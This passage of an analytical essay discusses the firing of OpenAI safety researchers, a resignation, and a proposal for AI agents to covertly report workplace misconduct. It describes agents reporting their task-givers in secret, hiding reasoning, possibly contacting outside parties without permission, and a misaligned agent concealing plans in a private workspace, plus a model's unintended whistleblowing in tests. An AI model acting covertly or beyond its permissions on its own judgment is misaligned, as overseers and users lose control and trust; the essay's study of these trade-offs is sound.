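The three had argued for keeping AI systems open to inspection. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI staff had read this text to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. During the summer, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he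 removed company secrets from the version he shared.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during their inquiry into the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal message system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

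On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

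| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Violations of clear policies on sensitive information | Balesni: putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Korbak: how he communicated with METR |
| Confidential information | The three mishandled it. OpenAI has not said what it was | None of them ever shared any with anyone outside the company |
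| Signal | Staff had no approval to use it, but it was not the only reason | Company leaders cited the disappearing messages, which are ordinary security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason. She had asked to lose the access, opened a message by mistake and reported it |
| Effect on other staff | OpenAI encourages debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders |

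According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred on 9 October to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter to its board, but gave no details. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Critics quickly treated the case as retaliation. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. In *We need a stronger effort to push AI companies to do better*, Wiblin argues that the reasons OpenAI gave the three were weak and different for each person, even though it dismissed them all at the same time. He thinks this makes the reasons look like pretexts.

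That argument has some force, but a single leak investigation can uncover different violations by different people. OpenAI may also have a good reason not to describe the information it was trying to protect. Balesni himself has said part of him hopes the cause was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The deleted messages would have been the best evidence for either side, but, as with a missing log, their absence doesn't show what they contained.

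Whether the three count as whistleblowers is also a legal question. SB 53 protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not a private conversation with an outside research group. Korbak's complaints about METR's access and Balesni's talks with a board member come closer to what the law protects, but Korbak and Balesni would still have to show that they were reporting the kind of danger it covers and that OpenAI dismissed them for doing so.

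The dismissals can weaken audits even if OpenAI is right about the violations. Employees who don't know which conversation led to a dismissal may avoid all such conversations, which could hinder inquiries like METR's that rely partly on talking to OpenAI's researchers. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced that October, staff should likewise share information with METR's people except in certain categories, including the designs of Anthropic's models. This makes it safer to talk about everything else, but the exception could cover a design change that made a model's reasoning unreadable.

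Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they complained too that OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar in August without mentioning the two employees' warnings about monitoring, which Congress could ask about only because somebody had told a newspaper.

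### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that October after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

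Robinson objects to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Its staff were divided. The blog thezvi, which collected their reactions, quotes Joshua Achiam calling the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". A colleague who posts as "roon" defended gradual release as a massive success.

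Robinson can describe how the company worked over several years, including the skills it lacked, and no log contains that. But his conclusion about its culture is general, so an investigator can't confirm it by checking a file, as they might with a report about a particular incident. His account should carry weight as the judgment of someone well placed to know, and dates and documents that others could check would strengthen it.

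His case also shows why it is difficult to count whistleblowers. Some commentators called his resignation whistleblowing, but he mainly accused OpenAI of not taking enough care. Staff running an internal channel for misconduct reports might have found nothing to investigate.

### Automation leaves fewer witnesses

Suppose ten people would notice a dangerous change to an AI system, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 65%. If AI agents take over most of the work and only two people would notice, the chance falls to 19%, even though each person is as likely to report as before.

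The remaining people may also understand less of what they see. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI systems take over research at AI companies, employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise theft or a breach of a safety framework. An employee who reads only an agent's weekly summary learns only what the agent included. At the brokerage, an agent could itself have changed the setting, and the engineer would then have had no reason to look at it.

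### AI systems that report misconduct

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving AI systems inside AI companies a reporting channel and training them to use it. These systems would already be doing other work, such as writing code or monitoring other agents. In one example, an agent improving a training program finds that someone has given an outside account access to unreleased models. It traces the change to the person who assigned its task, who has also switched off the alerts. The agent sends the evidence to the company's whistleblowing channel without telling that person.

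AI systems working inside an organization could see much of the evidence that people no longer read, including files, messages and logs. They would have no career or shares to lose by reporting what they found. It is simpler for them to raise a problem with whoever assigned the task, but that person may be responsible for it or may accidentally warn whoever is.

Under the proposal's draft instructions, the model should consider three things before reporting: how likely and serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks information that a human employee would have, and whether it can investigate without alerting anyone. For example, it might find that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. If it investigates and learns that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, it should not report.

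An AI system may see evidence that a company's self-reports are misleading. Suppose that over three conversations, a user asks it to leave a known failure out of an incident report, to soften a description of a model's dangerous behaviour, and to prepare answers for an outside audit that contradict the company's own data. Any one of these requests might not alarm a colleague, but the system can compare all three. It should record the evidence where the user can't see it, and carry on with the current task if that task is legitimate.

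### False reports and lost trust

Because serious misconduct is rare, even a fairly accurate reporter would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks in a month and ten of them involve misconduct. If the agents report nine of those ten, and wrongly report one in every thousand innocent tasks, reviewers receive about 1,000 false reports and nine true ones. At half an hour per report, the reviewers would spend about 500 hours reading and could easily miss the nine true ones.

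Agents could file fewer reports by investigating first, but that takes computing time away from the user's task. Reviewers also have to allow for deception, since someone could plant false evidence for an agent to find in order to damage a colleague's career.

Employees who think every assistant is a potential informant may keep sensitive discussions away from AI systems, which would also leave auditors with a less complete record. *AIs as Whistleblowers* considers the extra loss of privacy small, because AI companies already plan extensive internal monitoring and an agent would read only what its permissions allow, but this may not reassure employees.

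Secrecy creates a different risk. To report on its user, an agent may need a private workspace and may have to hide some of its reasoning from that user. A misaligned agent could use the same secrecy to conceal its own plans. The proposal would therefore let the company's monitors see the workspace and the reasoning, but a corrupt member of the monitoring team could then read the report.

Developers don't currently want AI models to act as whistleblowers. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did something like whistleblowing when researchers placed it in an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic described this as unintended and recommended against giving such models powerful tools where they might come across apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

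### Who would control the reporter

The company would train the AI system, set its permissions, decide which conduct it should report and choose who reads the reports. It could weaken the system with a new instruction or secretly sabotage the reporting channel. A human whistleblower can resign, hire a lawyer and remember what happened, but an AI system keeps only the memory the company allows. Its reports would therefore be much less useful for exposing dishonest managers than for helping honest ones catch a thief.

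Sending reports to a regulator would help when the company's leaders are involved in the misconduct. But it would also disclose confidential information on the judgment of an AI system that may lack context, and repeated false reports could lead to unwarranted investigations. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open when an agent should use an outside channel, and whether it should contact the police if no approved channel exists. Letting agents decide these questions for themselves would be hard to reconcile with the effort to stop them from accessing outside systems without permission.

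In a more cautious arrangement, the company's reviewers would read the reports and an outside custodian would keep an encrypted copy of each one. If an incident were later discovered, an auditor could decrypt the copies and check whether an agent had warned the company. The auditor could also occasionally stage violations and count how many produced a report, much as colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution auditors' measurements unannounced.

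Companies have little commercial reason to adopt a system that lets AIs report misconduct, since it could expose their own, so *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that regulation may be necessary. Ordinary monitoring might also catch most of the same problems. Until tests show how reliable AI reporters are, a report from one is best used as a reason to examine the log and question the people involved. Questioning them helps only if some of them still understand the work well enough to answer.
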